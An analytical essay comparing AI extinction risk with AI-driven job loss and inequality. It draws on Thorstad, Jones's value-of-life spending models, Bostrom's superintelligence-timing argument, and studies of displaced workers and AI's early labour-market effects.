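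These corrections can change which projects look best. Thorstad reworked a published estimate that a 250 billion dollar programme against biological catastrophes would, in the most favourable case, cost 12.5 cents per year of life saved. Including a 20 percent risk of extinction per century from all causes raised the cost to 50 dollars. Assuming that the programme reduced biological risk only in this century raised it to 250 dollars. The best global health charities save a year of life for about 100 dollars.

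But the growth table leaves out sudden growth. Thorstad presented an earlier version of the argument in a 2022 post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and a commenter suggested that a century could eventually be worth more than a billion times as much as ours. Suppose each century from the next one on were worth a billion times as much as ours, and the risk stayed at 20 percent. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent would then be worth about 80 million times as much as the present century, although humanity would still probably die out soon. So a high risk does not always refute the astronomical claim.

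Thorstad's best answer is that wealth is not the same as well-being. He says that Elon Musk is more than a million times richer than he is but does not have a million times his well-being. Demographers also expect the world's population to shrink eventually. A billionfold increase in total well-being would therefore probably require vast numbers of new minds, perhaps digital ones, to come into existence within a few centuries and have lives worth living.

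### Could AI end the danger?

The usual way to combine a high risk of extinction with an enormous future is to suppose that the risk will soon fall and stay low, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, and each century has the same value. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 times the value of the present century, or 160 times if the later risk is 0.01 percent. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, these figures fall to 0.4 and 3, because we would probably not survive to the safe period anyway. In Thorstad's analogy, someone who faces a 20 percent chance of death every day for a weekend should put great effort into staying alive, but someone who faces it every day for a year should try to enjoy the time left.

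Thorstad considers several reasons why the risk might fall. Humanity might become wiser, but he finds no detailed account of how this would reduce the risk by so much. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, though probably not against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Thorstad thinks one of the best reasons is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology, rather than consumption, causes most of the risk, and that countries tend to underspend on protection that benefits the whole world.

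A commenter on his earlier post gave a more general reason to take the hypothesis seriously. The risk cannot have been 20 percent per century throughout history, or we would almost certainly not be here. It must have risen recently, and it is not obviously more likely to stay high forever than to fall again. This seems right, but the astronomical claim holds only if the risk falls very far and fairly soon.

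AI might bring about this kind of fall in risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who suggests that AI with the right goals could block threats from other AI, and that AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If this happened by the end of the century, and the risk fell from 20 percent this century to 0.01 percent in each later one, cutting the present risk by a tenth would be worth 200 centuries. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the same cut would be worth 20,000 centuries. The value of the cut would then also depend on the present level of risk, as the pessimist thought, so doubling today's risk would double the value of cutting it by a tenth.

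In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets this possibility aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. He casts doubt on part of it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself rapidly to a level far above human intelligence. He says that new ideas get harder to find, and that doubling the power of computer chips came to require about 18 times as much research effort as it once did. If AI improves gradually, a single project is less likely to gain enough power to impose safety on the world.

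That answer is incomplete, because Thorstad's evidence comes from decades in which people did the research, so it is a weak guide to what happens when AI does much of it. AI could also help enforce treaties without a sudden leap in intelligence. People who believe that AI could soon kill everyone credit it with enormous power, so they cannot easily rule out that it could also protect us a great deal. But a technology can be very dangerous without making anyone safe, so they still have to show that this protection is likely.

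If institutions enforced by AI kept humanity safe for millions of years, they might also preserve whatever distribution of wealth and power existed when people set them up. Someone who relies on such institutions to defend the larger stakes premise will therefore find it harder to accept independence.

Doubts about AI risk can also weaken the case for putting the far future first. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the arguments for that risk fail, work on problems such as poverty and global health becomes relatively more attractive.

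### Do populations recover from lesser disasters?

Parfit's comparison also depends on whether the population would recover after the war that kills 99 percent. If it never recovered, that war too would permanently destroy much of the future. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept that each additional good life adds the same value, no matter when it occurs. They ask whether standard population models support the assumption that humanity would recover.

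In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. When many people die, each survivor has more land and other resources, so the survivors become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old limit. Recovery therefore holds in this model. But industrial economies have largely escaped this limit, and people have had fewer children as they became richer. Alexandrie and Eden think the model could become relevant again if AI made machine labour so plentiful that energy or land became scarce.

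In the other two models, the population does not fully recover. If social norms determine family size, a population halved by a disaster stays half as large as it would otherwise have been. In the Barro-Becker model, parents care about both consumption and children. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes children more affordable but also means parents lose more pay when they take time away from work. With the values Alexandrie and Eden choose, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13 percent, but larger losses short of extinction grow worse over time.

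To compare disasters, Alexandrie and Eden divide the percentage of lives lost in the long run by the percentage lost at the start. Extinction scores 1 because both percentages are 100. A war that permanently halved the population would also score 1, so preventing it could be as cost-effective as preventing extinction. This does not mean that the two disasters are equally bad. Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments already divide their spending sensibly for the benefit of people alive now, and have therefore already taken the cheapest measures against each disaster. If governments spend less on preventing extinction from AI than the interests of people alive now would justify, preventing it could still be the better investment.

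One of Alexandrie and Eden's examples looks like an argument for redistribution. They start with malaria bed nets, which save a life for about $5,000, and add about $40,000 of capital for each person saved, so that wages and wealth per person stay the same. If the Barro-Becker model held forever, a $100 donation would add about 2.75 × 10^11 lives in the long run, roughly a thousand times as many as a published estimate for biosecurity. They warn against taking the number literally, because people might one day reproduce in completely different ways.

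The future lives in this example come from saving someone who then has children, who have children of their own, while the capital keeps the larger population from becoming poorer. They do not come from greater equality, even though most of the money would go to a poor region. Alexandrie and Eden restrict their comparison to policies that matter mainly through the number of people who live, and leave out improvements in the quality of life.

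Policies on AI and jobs, such as retraining translators who have lost their jobs or taxing AI profits to pay for a basic income, usually affect how well people live more than how many people live. They might change how many children people have, but in the Barro-Becker model higher wages can raise or lower the birth rate. So the result weakens the claim that only preventing extinction can affect the size of the distant future, but it does not show that protecting jobs would affect it too.

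## The argument from the lives of people now alive

Extinction would also kill the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Someone who gives no weight to future generations can therefore still defend the larger stakes premise using cost-benefit analysis, the method governments use to decide whether a crash barrier or a clean-air rule is worth its cost.

That method relies on the value of a statistical life, the sum that policymakers use to value preventing one expected death, rather than the death of a particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US government agencies use a figure of about $10 million.

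Jones applies this figure to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. The value is this high because it covers all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spreading the $100,000 over that time comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

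Because the answer is in dollars, we can compare it with an economic loss. A slump that cut average income by 10 percent would cost each American $8,500 a year, so it would have to last about 12 years to be as bad as a 1 percent risk of extinction, 59 years to match a 5 percent risk, and only 14 months to match a 0.1 percent risk. So extinction can easily be the larger problem for people now alive, but the ratio is far smaller than the astronomical ones that come from counting future lives, and it depends heavily on the probability of extinction.

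The method is less reliable for large risks and for losses that fall unevenly. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from small risks, and someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death could not pay $5 million to avoid a 50 percent chance. An average loss of $8,500 does far more harm if it falls entirely on a tenth of the population than if everyone shares it equally.

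### How much is it worth spending?

What people would pay to be rid of a risk is not yet what they should spend, because the spending might not work. To include this, Jones considers a person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where V is again the well-being of the rest of their life and β the discount for delay. One more unit of spending costs them u′(c), the well-being they would have got from consuming it. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and each unit of risk removed is worth βV. At the best level of spending, the cost and the benefit of the last unit are equal:

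u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Now multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c)c. If η stands for −δ′(x)x/δ(x), the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, this gives

x/c = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

So spending relative to consumption equals the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life. The last factor measures life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. For the other two factors, Jones takes a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percent of its level. Then

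x/c = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This is only a rough guide, since both the risk and the effectiveness of spending depend on how much people already spend. To solve the problem fully, Jones assumes that a 1 percent risk arrives after ten years and that no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, cutting the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, according to Jones's slides from August 2025. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

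Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random ones, including risks from 0 to 2 percent and values of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs and nearly always zero in the rest. These runs don't count future generations. If people also care about a future population only as large as today's, the baseline answer rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

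The best spending is zero when

ξ × T × W < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the fraction of a year's GDP that people would pay to remove all of that risk. In the baseline, W is 0.6, because the removable risk is half a percent and a life ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption. The product ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. It would also be zero if money were one-fifth as effective, since the product would be 0.6. Someone could therefore agree that extinction would be terrible and still not want to spend anything on preventing it.

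The percentages in the March 2025 draft look too high, though, even if we accept Jones's value of life. Spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years totals 158 percent of a year's GDP and removes a third of a percentage point of risk. But at $10 million a life, removing a whole percentage point is worth only about 118 percent of a year's GDP. The discrepancy seems to come from comparing ten years of spending with the well-being from a single year of consumption. If we count all ten years, T drops out of the condition above, the product becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and optimal spending in the baseline is zero. The 1.8 percent figure also becomes 0.18 percent a year when we spread it over the decade.

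This correction weakens the case for spending when the risk is low, but does not eliminate it. With a risk of 5 percent and everything else unchanged, the corrected model recommends spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones's more modest suggestion, that $100 billion a year is easy to justify, also holds up fairly well. That amount is about $300 per American, which is worth paying if each year's spending lowers everyone's chance of dying by 0.003 percentage points. This reduction is two to three times what the baseline assumptions imply, but the first $100 billion could well achieve more than the average, because researchers would try the most promising ideas first.

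### What a donor could buy

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much good a donor could do with far less than $100 billion, counting only people now alive. The 7.6 billion people then living had an average of 32.5 years left, so they would have lost 247 billion years of life in an extinction. The post assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and that spending $1 billion in a year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth. After allowing for uncertainty, its average estimate is about $9,200 per year of life saved.

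This is good value by the standards of healthcare in rich countries. But the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, which is roughly 90 times better value. A donor who cared only about living people and accepted this estimate would therefore give to the poor first.

A commenter on the post reached the opposite conclusion from the same ethical assumptions. They put the risk from AI at 10 percent over 50 years and supposed that an extra $1 billion of safety research would lower it to 9.9 percent. That would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $125 each, whereas a leading malaria charity needs at least $3,000 to save one. The commenter assumed that $1 billion would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, compared with one in a million in the post. Both figures are guesses, and the choice between them affects the conclusion here more than any view about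 future generations does.

### How much risk is growth worth?

AI that might kill people might make them rich, so we can also ask how much risk the wealth would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent every year it runs, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times what they consume in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, while the gain is 10 percent. Running the AI is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

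How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c) years of consumption, where c is consumption relative to today's level. The value of a year of life reaches 10 years of consumption after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer. By then the cumulative chance of extinction is about a third, and Jones's representative person would accept that risk.

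The answer changes sharply if the benefit of extra money falls faster as people get richer. Economists measure how fast it falls with a parameter, γ, which is 1 in the logarithmic case and often 2 or 3 in their models. When γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. They should then stop the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a total risk of 4 percent. When γ is 3, they should stop when the total risk reaches 2 percent. In the August 2025 slides, Jones sums up both cases as "2% or less". If the AI's yearly risk is 2 percent rather than 1, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, while the gain is only 10 percent, so nobody should switch it on, whatever γ is.

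In a second version, people face the whole risk at once, and if the AI succeeds, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| How fast the benefits of money fade | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

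The middle column is good evidence for the larger stakes premise. Unless well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of wealth, even infinite wealth for everybody would not be worth a 10 percent risk of extinction, counting only the interests of people now alive. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). Their imagined planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and would prefer a future with the risk only if wealth could increase well-being without limit.

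The last column differs because it allows for AI curing diseases as well as raising incomes. Halving the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. More income adds little to an already comfortable life, but another hundred years would add a lot, and extinction would take away the same kind of good. If people did not discount the future at all, they would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double their life expectancy. With Jones's discounting, the figure is between 25 and 30 percent, though someone dying of cancer might accept a higher risk.

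### When the gains are unequal

Both of Jones's models have one representative person, who receives the average gain and runs the average risk. Jones observes that poor people would accept more risk than rich people for the same growth, because extra money does more for them. But this argument assumes the growth reaches them. If AI's profits go mainly to the owners of AI companies, many people will face the same chance of death for a much smaller reward.

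Here is an illustration using the logarithmic case. Let a person's well-being be u = 6 + ln(c), where c is their income compared with today's, and let death count as zero. If their income would be k times as large after a success, they break even at a risk of p when

(1 − p)(6 + ln k) = 6

| Income if AI succeeds | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times today's | 54% |
| 10 times today's | 28% |
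| Twice today's | 10% |
| One and a half times today's | 6% |
| The same as today's | 0% |
| Half of today's | Worse off even without any risk |

At a 10 percent risk of extinction, someone whose income would rise tenfold should want to go ahead, while someone whose income would rise by half should want to stop. They can disagree without either making a mistake or valuing life differently, because they stand to gain different amounts. So who could consent to a given risk depends on how the gains would be shared, and a displaced worker who expects a lower income has no reason to accept any risk.

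A planner who just adds up everyone's well-being should also accept less risk of extinction when the gains are unequal. Suppose average income rises tenfold because a tenth of the population becomes 91 times richer while everyone else's income stays the same. Jones's representative person would still accept a 28 percent risk. But average well-being rises only from 6 to about 6.45, so the planner should accept no more than 7 percent, and the nine in ten people who gain nothing should accept no risk at all.

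The exact percentages depend on using a logarithm, which assumes people are more willing to gamble than most economists think. With γ = 2, the person who becomes ten times richer would break even at 13 percent instead of 28, and the one who gains nothing would still break even at zero. But we can't simply apply γ = 2 to a very unequal world, because it implies that life is worth nothing at a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and value their lives.

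Sharing the profits widely would give more people a reason to accept the risk, without making anyone safer. A campaigner who wants to stop AI might worry that a generous basic income would win public support for building it. But the people who now decide how fast to build AI are probably among those who would gain most, so their break-even risk may be far above the public's. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are simply less averse to risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks than would be best for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger.

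### Waiting for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets future lives aside and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ageing and disease. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the risk of immediate extinction is p, going ahead lengthens the average life when

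(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

or when p is below about 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those choices are between launching the AI now and never launching it. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. If the risk is 20 percent today and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people die in that year, and each of them loses an 80 percent chance of a very long life, which lowers the average chance of such a life by about 2 points too. The best delay is therefore short, about eight months. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay is about nine years, and with 5 percent it is best not to wait.

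Bostrom also considers people who care less about distant years, or who value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Both assumptions generally favour longer waits, though seldom very long ones. In a more detailed version of the model, safety research goes fastest once developers have a finished system to test. He then advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", or developing the AI quickly and pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He warns that the models leave out too much to support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

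On these assumptions, the reason to hurry that Bostrom noted in 2003 can outweigh a substantial risk of extinction, and an 80-year-old may reasonably feel it more strongly than most people. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch.

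That conclusion depends on everyone getting the treatment. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out most questions about who would benefit, and a commenter on the online copy pointed out how much this matters. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97 percent to about 1 in 80,000. Few people expect access to be that narrow, and treatments often get cheaper, but poor people have less reason to hurry if they are less likely to be treated.

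Other commenters objected to the ethics. Jan Kulveit wrote that a count of healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this way of counting is right, all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He added that concern for one's children favours waiting, but concern for one's parents favours hurrying.

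The results change greatly if people care even a little about future generations. One commenter reprogrammed the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 20 percent risk, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and those people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. Many parents make larger sacrifices for their children, so it is hard to argue that living people would want the shorter delay.

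Another objection is that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that the prospect of such a breakthrough could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years, but he gives no estimate of how likely it is. When pressed on this, he answered that progress on longevity has been slow and that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen first. That is a fair reply, but the best length of delay still depends on the probability of a breakthrough, which nobody in the exchange had tried to estimate.

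## The harm done by job loss and inequality when humanity survives

The simplest objection to the view that extinction risk makes AI's effects on jobs and inequality unimportant is that unemployment and poverty are bad in themselves for the people who experience them. Someone who thinks the stakes of extinction are larger can accept this and still say that the harm is small by comparison. To judge that, we need to know roughly how much losing a job harms people and how many people will lose their jobs because of AI.

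### What losing a job costs

Some of the best evidence comes from Pennsylvania, which had a severe recession in the early 1980s. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) followed the quarterly pay of a 5 percent sample of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. They studied people, mostly in their thirties and forties, who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974 and left it between 1980 and 1986. If the firm's workforce had shrunk by more than 30 percent from its late-1970s peak, they counted the departure as part of a mass layoff, since few people leave such a firm by choice. They compared these workers with similar people who had kept their jobs.

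In the long run, the displaced workers' annual losses averaged 25 percent of their earnings. Their pay began to fall before they left their jobs and showed no sign of a full recovery by the end of the data. Those who found work in a similar firm also took a large pay cut, so the loss did not come only from having to change industry. The old jobs may have paid better because workers had skills that were useful only there, but Jacobson and colleagues could not identify the reason. They also excluded anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages in Pennsylvania, so we learn little from their study about people who never worked again.

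In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched men in the same records to death records up to 2006. In the year after men lost their jobs, their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The gap narrowed quickly, but 20 years later it was still 10 to 15 percent. If it lasted for the rest of his life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age were little affected.

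Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting both the workers a shrinking firm kept and those it let go. Firms laying off their least healthy workers first could not bias this comparison, and its results agreed with the main ones. Men who lost more pay also tended to have larger increases in their death rate. Lower average earnings could account for half to three quarters of the long-run effect.

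European studies have had mixed results. In Sweden, men who lost their jobs when a workplace closed died at a higher rate for up to four years, but a Finnish study found no such effect. Europeans usually keep their health insurance when they lose a job and often lose less pay than Americans do, which may explain some of the difference from the Pennsylvania results. We also can't estimate deaths by multiplying the Pennsylvania figures by a national unemployment rate, because death rates in the whole population tend to fall during recessions. Perhaps people who keep their jobs have more time to look after themselves.

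A translator who loses a job to AI after 15 years at the same agency is in a similar position to the men in Pennsylvania. The translator may be worse off, because those men could look for the same kind of work at a healthier firm, while AI could reduce the demand for translators everywhere. But Pennsylvania was in a deep recession, and an economy growing quickly because of AI would have more money to compensate workers who lose their jobs, and perhaps more vacancies.

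Early evidence suggests that workers displaced by AI suffer losses similar in size to those seen before. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after AI-related layoffs* reports that the bank studied more than 15,000 Americans who lost their jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those whom AI had probably displaced took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers, and they were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The bank's economist compared this with earlier waves of technological change. The survey had no question about whether AI caused the job loss, so the bank inferred this mainly from each person's occupation and industry.

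None of these studies covers young people who don't get hired in the first place, which so far seems to be the more common way AI does harm.

### What AI has done to work so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined the payroll records of several million US workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But they did find that fewer workers aged 22 to 25 are employed in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where it could do the most work. In the most exposed two fifths of occupations, employment of these young workers has fallen by about 11 percent since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while in the other three fifths it has risen by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest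 (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly responded. Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people rather than laying off those they already employ, and the decline is concentrated in jobs where AI does tasks for people instead of helping them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they have not shown AI to be the cause. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Employment in more and less exposed jobs was also diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic.

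Danish researchers have the advantage of knowing which firms use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with their own earlier rates of growth. By late 2025, these firms had fallen about 11 percent further below their trend than firms that did not use AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, again through reduced hiring rather than layoffs or lower wages. The effect was too small to show up in total Danish employment. Firms that adopted AI may already have planned to shrink for other reasons, so this does not prove that AI was the cause either.

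French data suggest that experienced workers may not be safe. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a study of job vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and a French observatory of threatened jobs. Within the same sector, an extra 10 percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch. The gap was similar for beginners and for people with more than four years' experience. But fewer vacancies need not mean fewer jobs, because people may be leaving their jobs less often. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that both permanent hires of young people and contract terminations have fallen in France. Firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as others.

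Several other studies find little or no effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. This remained true when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Roberto Iacono, an economist at the Norwegian university NTNU, found no solid evidence that AI had displaced young workers in Norway, although his data end in March 2025. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that the job market for young people began to worsen before large language models arrived.

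These results can be reconciled. A graduate who can't find a programming job may take one in a shop, which lowers employment in an occupation exposed to AI without adding to unemployment. The group affected is also small. The Dallas Fed calculated that if the whole decline in employment among young, highly exposed workers had turned into unemployment, the US unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

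Surveys of employers and workers give a similar impression. OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which covers 14 countries, found few firms that had cut jobs mainly because of AI. Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* reports that 11 percent of the surveyed employers using AI had reduced their staff over the previous year. Only 9 percent of those, or about 1 percent of all employers using AI, named AI as the main reason. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed Americans in which about 3 percent had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 6 percent had moved into a role that AI created. The poll did not include people who had lost a job and were still out of work.

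The evidence on inequality is harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, the labour share in US business fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent over the year after inflation, but workers' share shrank because output per hour rose faster, by 2.1 percent. AI may not be responsible for much of this. In Roytburg (2026), the economist Gregory Daco attributes the productivity gains mainly to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. But he expects AI to concentrate profits in fewer firms, and he sees no limit to how far the labour share could fall.

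So the harm plausibly attributable to AI is still modest, and it falls mostly on people starting their careers. I would not infer that it will stay modest, because the gap for young Americans has widened steadily and employers have had little time to reorganise around systems that can do a day's work unaided.

### Countries without a claim on the profits

A rich country that loses jobs to AI can often tax the companies that gain, but a poorer country may have no such companies to tax. Suppose an American bank pays a firm in Manila $100 million a year to answer customers' calls, then replaces it with an AI system that costs $20 million a year. The bank saves $80 million and an American AI company earns $20 million, and both pay most of their taxes in the United States. The Philippines loses $100 million of export income and gets nothing new to tax. Even a generous basic income paid for by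 American AI profits would not help the workers in Manila unless Americans chose to send some of the money abroad.

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that poorer countries will remain consumers of AI and depend on technology and rules from elsewhere, because data centres, training data and research are concentrated in rich countries. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, losing a dollar also does 30 times as much harm to someone living on $2,000 a year as to someone living on $60,000.

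Poorer countries have some protection because fewer of their people do the office work that AI handles best, but this also limits what they can gain. In Asianet Newsable's *OECD Economist Says AI Is Not Eliminating Jobs on a Global Scale*, Stijn Broecke of the OECD says that India has relatively few people in the skilled occupations where AI raises productivity most. A farm labourer may still benefit from cheap medical advice or better weather forecasts. Nearly all the studies above come from the United States and Europe, so we know much less about AI's effects on call centres in Manila or software firms in Bangalore.

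### A comparison in years of life

We can compare job loss and extinction by the years of life each would take. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose AI displaces 50 million workers and each loses 1.25 years of life, the middle of the range estimated for Pennsylvania. Together they lose 62.5 million years. If everyone died, 8.2 billion people with an average of 40 years left would lose 328 billion years. The first total is 0.019 percent of the second, so in years of life, displacing 50 million workers is about as bad as adding 0.02 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

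By this measure, a 1 percent risk of extinction is about 50 times as bad as the displacement, while a 0.08 percent risk is only about four times as bad. In the survey of AI experts described earlier, 0.08 percent was the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if AI progress is slow, though not every such catastrophe would kill everyone.

The comparison omits a lot, including lost income. Under the previous section's logarithmic formula, where well-being is 6 + ln(c), cutting someone's income by a quarter lowers their well-being by 0.29, or about 5 percent of an average year's. Over 25 years, the loss adds up to about 1.2 years' worth of well-being, almost as much as the lost years of life. The table includes this income loss and also shows what happens if far more people lose their jobs.

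| Workers displaced | Equivalent extinction risk, counting only years of life | Counting lost income too |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.02 percentage points | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The table leaves out the effect on workers' families, the loss of purpose and standing that often comes with losing a job, and people who never get hired. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction look far worse. The figure of 1.25 years may be too high for most of the world, since it comes from American men who lost long-held jobs in a severe recession.

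Even 0.02 percentage points matters. The 62.5 million years in the example equal the years of life lost if about 1.6 million people each died 40 years early. Few people would excuse a government for failing to prevent that many deaths on the grounds that a different disaster might kill billions.

The ratio also compares the total size of the two problems, not how much good more spending on each would do. A policy that prevented a tenth of the harm would save about 6 million years of life, as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 50,000. Someone who would rather spend the money on preventing extinction has to expect it to reduce the risk by at least that much.

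### Views that don't simply add up harms

The comparison assumes that a year of life matters equally whoever loses it, and that many small losses can outweigh a few large ones. Some moral views reject one or both assumptions.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. They would therefore give extra weight to the losses of a displaced worker in poverty. But extinction would also kill the worst off, so the same weights make it worse. Suppose each year lost by someone in the poorest tenth of humanity counts ten times as much as a year lost by anyone else, and all 50 million displaced workers belong to that tenth. Their losses now count as 625 million years. Extinction counts as 623 billion years, because it would kill everyone, including the 820 million people with the higher weight. The displacement is then as bad as a 0.1 percentage point risk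 of extinction, instead of 0.02. This is five times as much, but still small if the risk of extinction is several percent.

Giving priority to the worst off makes more difference to how we spend money within economic policy. For example, it would favour a cash payment to unemployed workers in Manila over retraining for well-paid programmers. Egalitarians instead object to large gaps between people as such. Extinction would remove every gap by killing everyone, which nobody regards as an improvement, so egalitarians must also care about how well people live. An egalitarian who cares about both will want to prevent extinction and narrow the gaps among survivors.

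Contractualists go further and compare individuals' objections instead of adding them together. On their view, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably object to any set of rules that allowed it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the example of a technician receiving painful electric shocks at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing the technician would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks we should do it however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the technician's.

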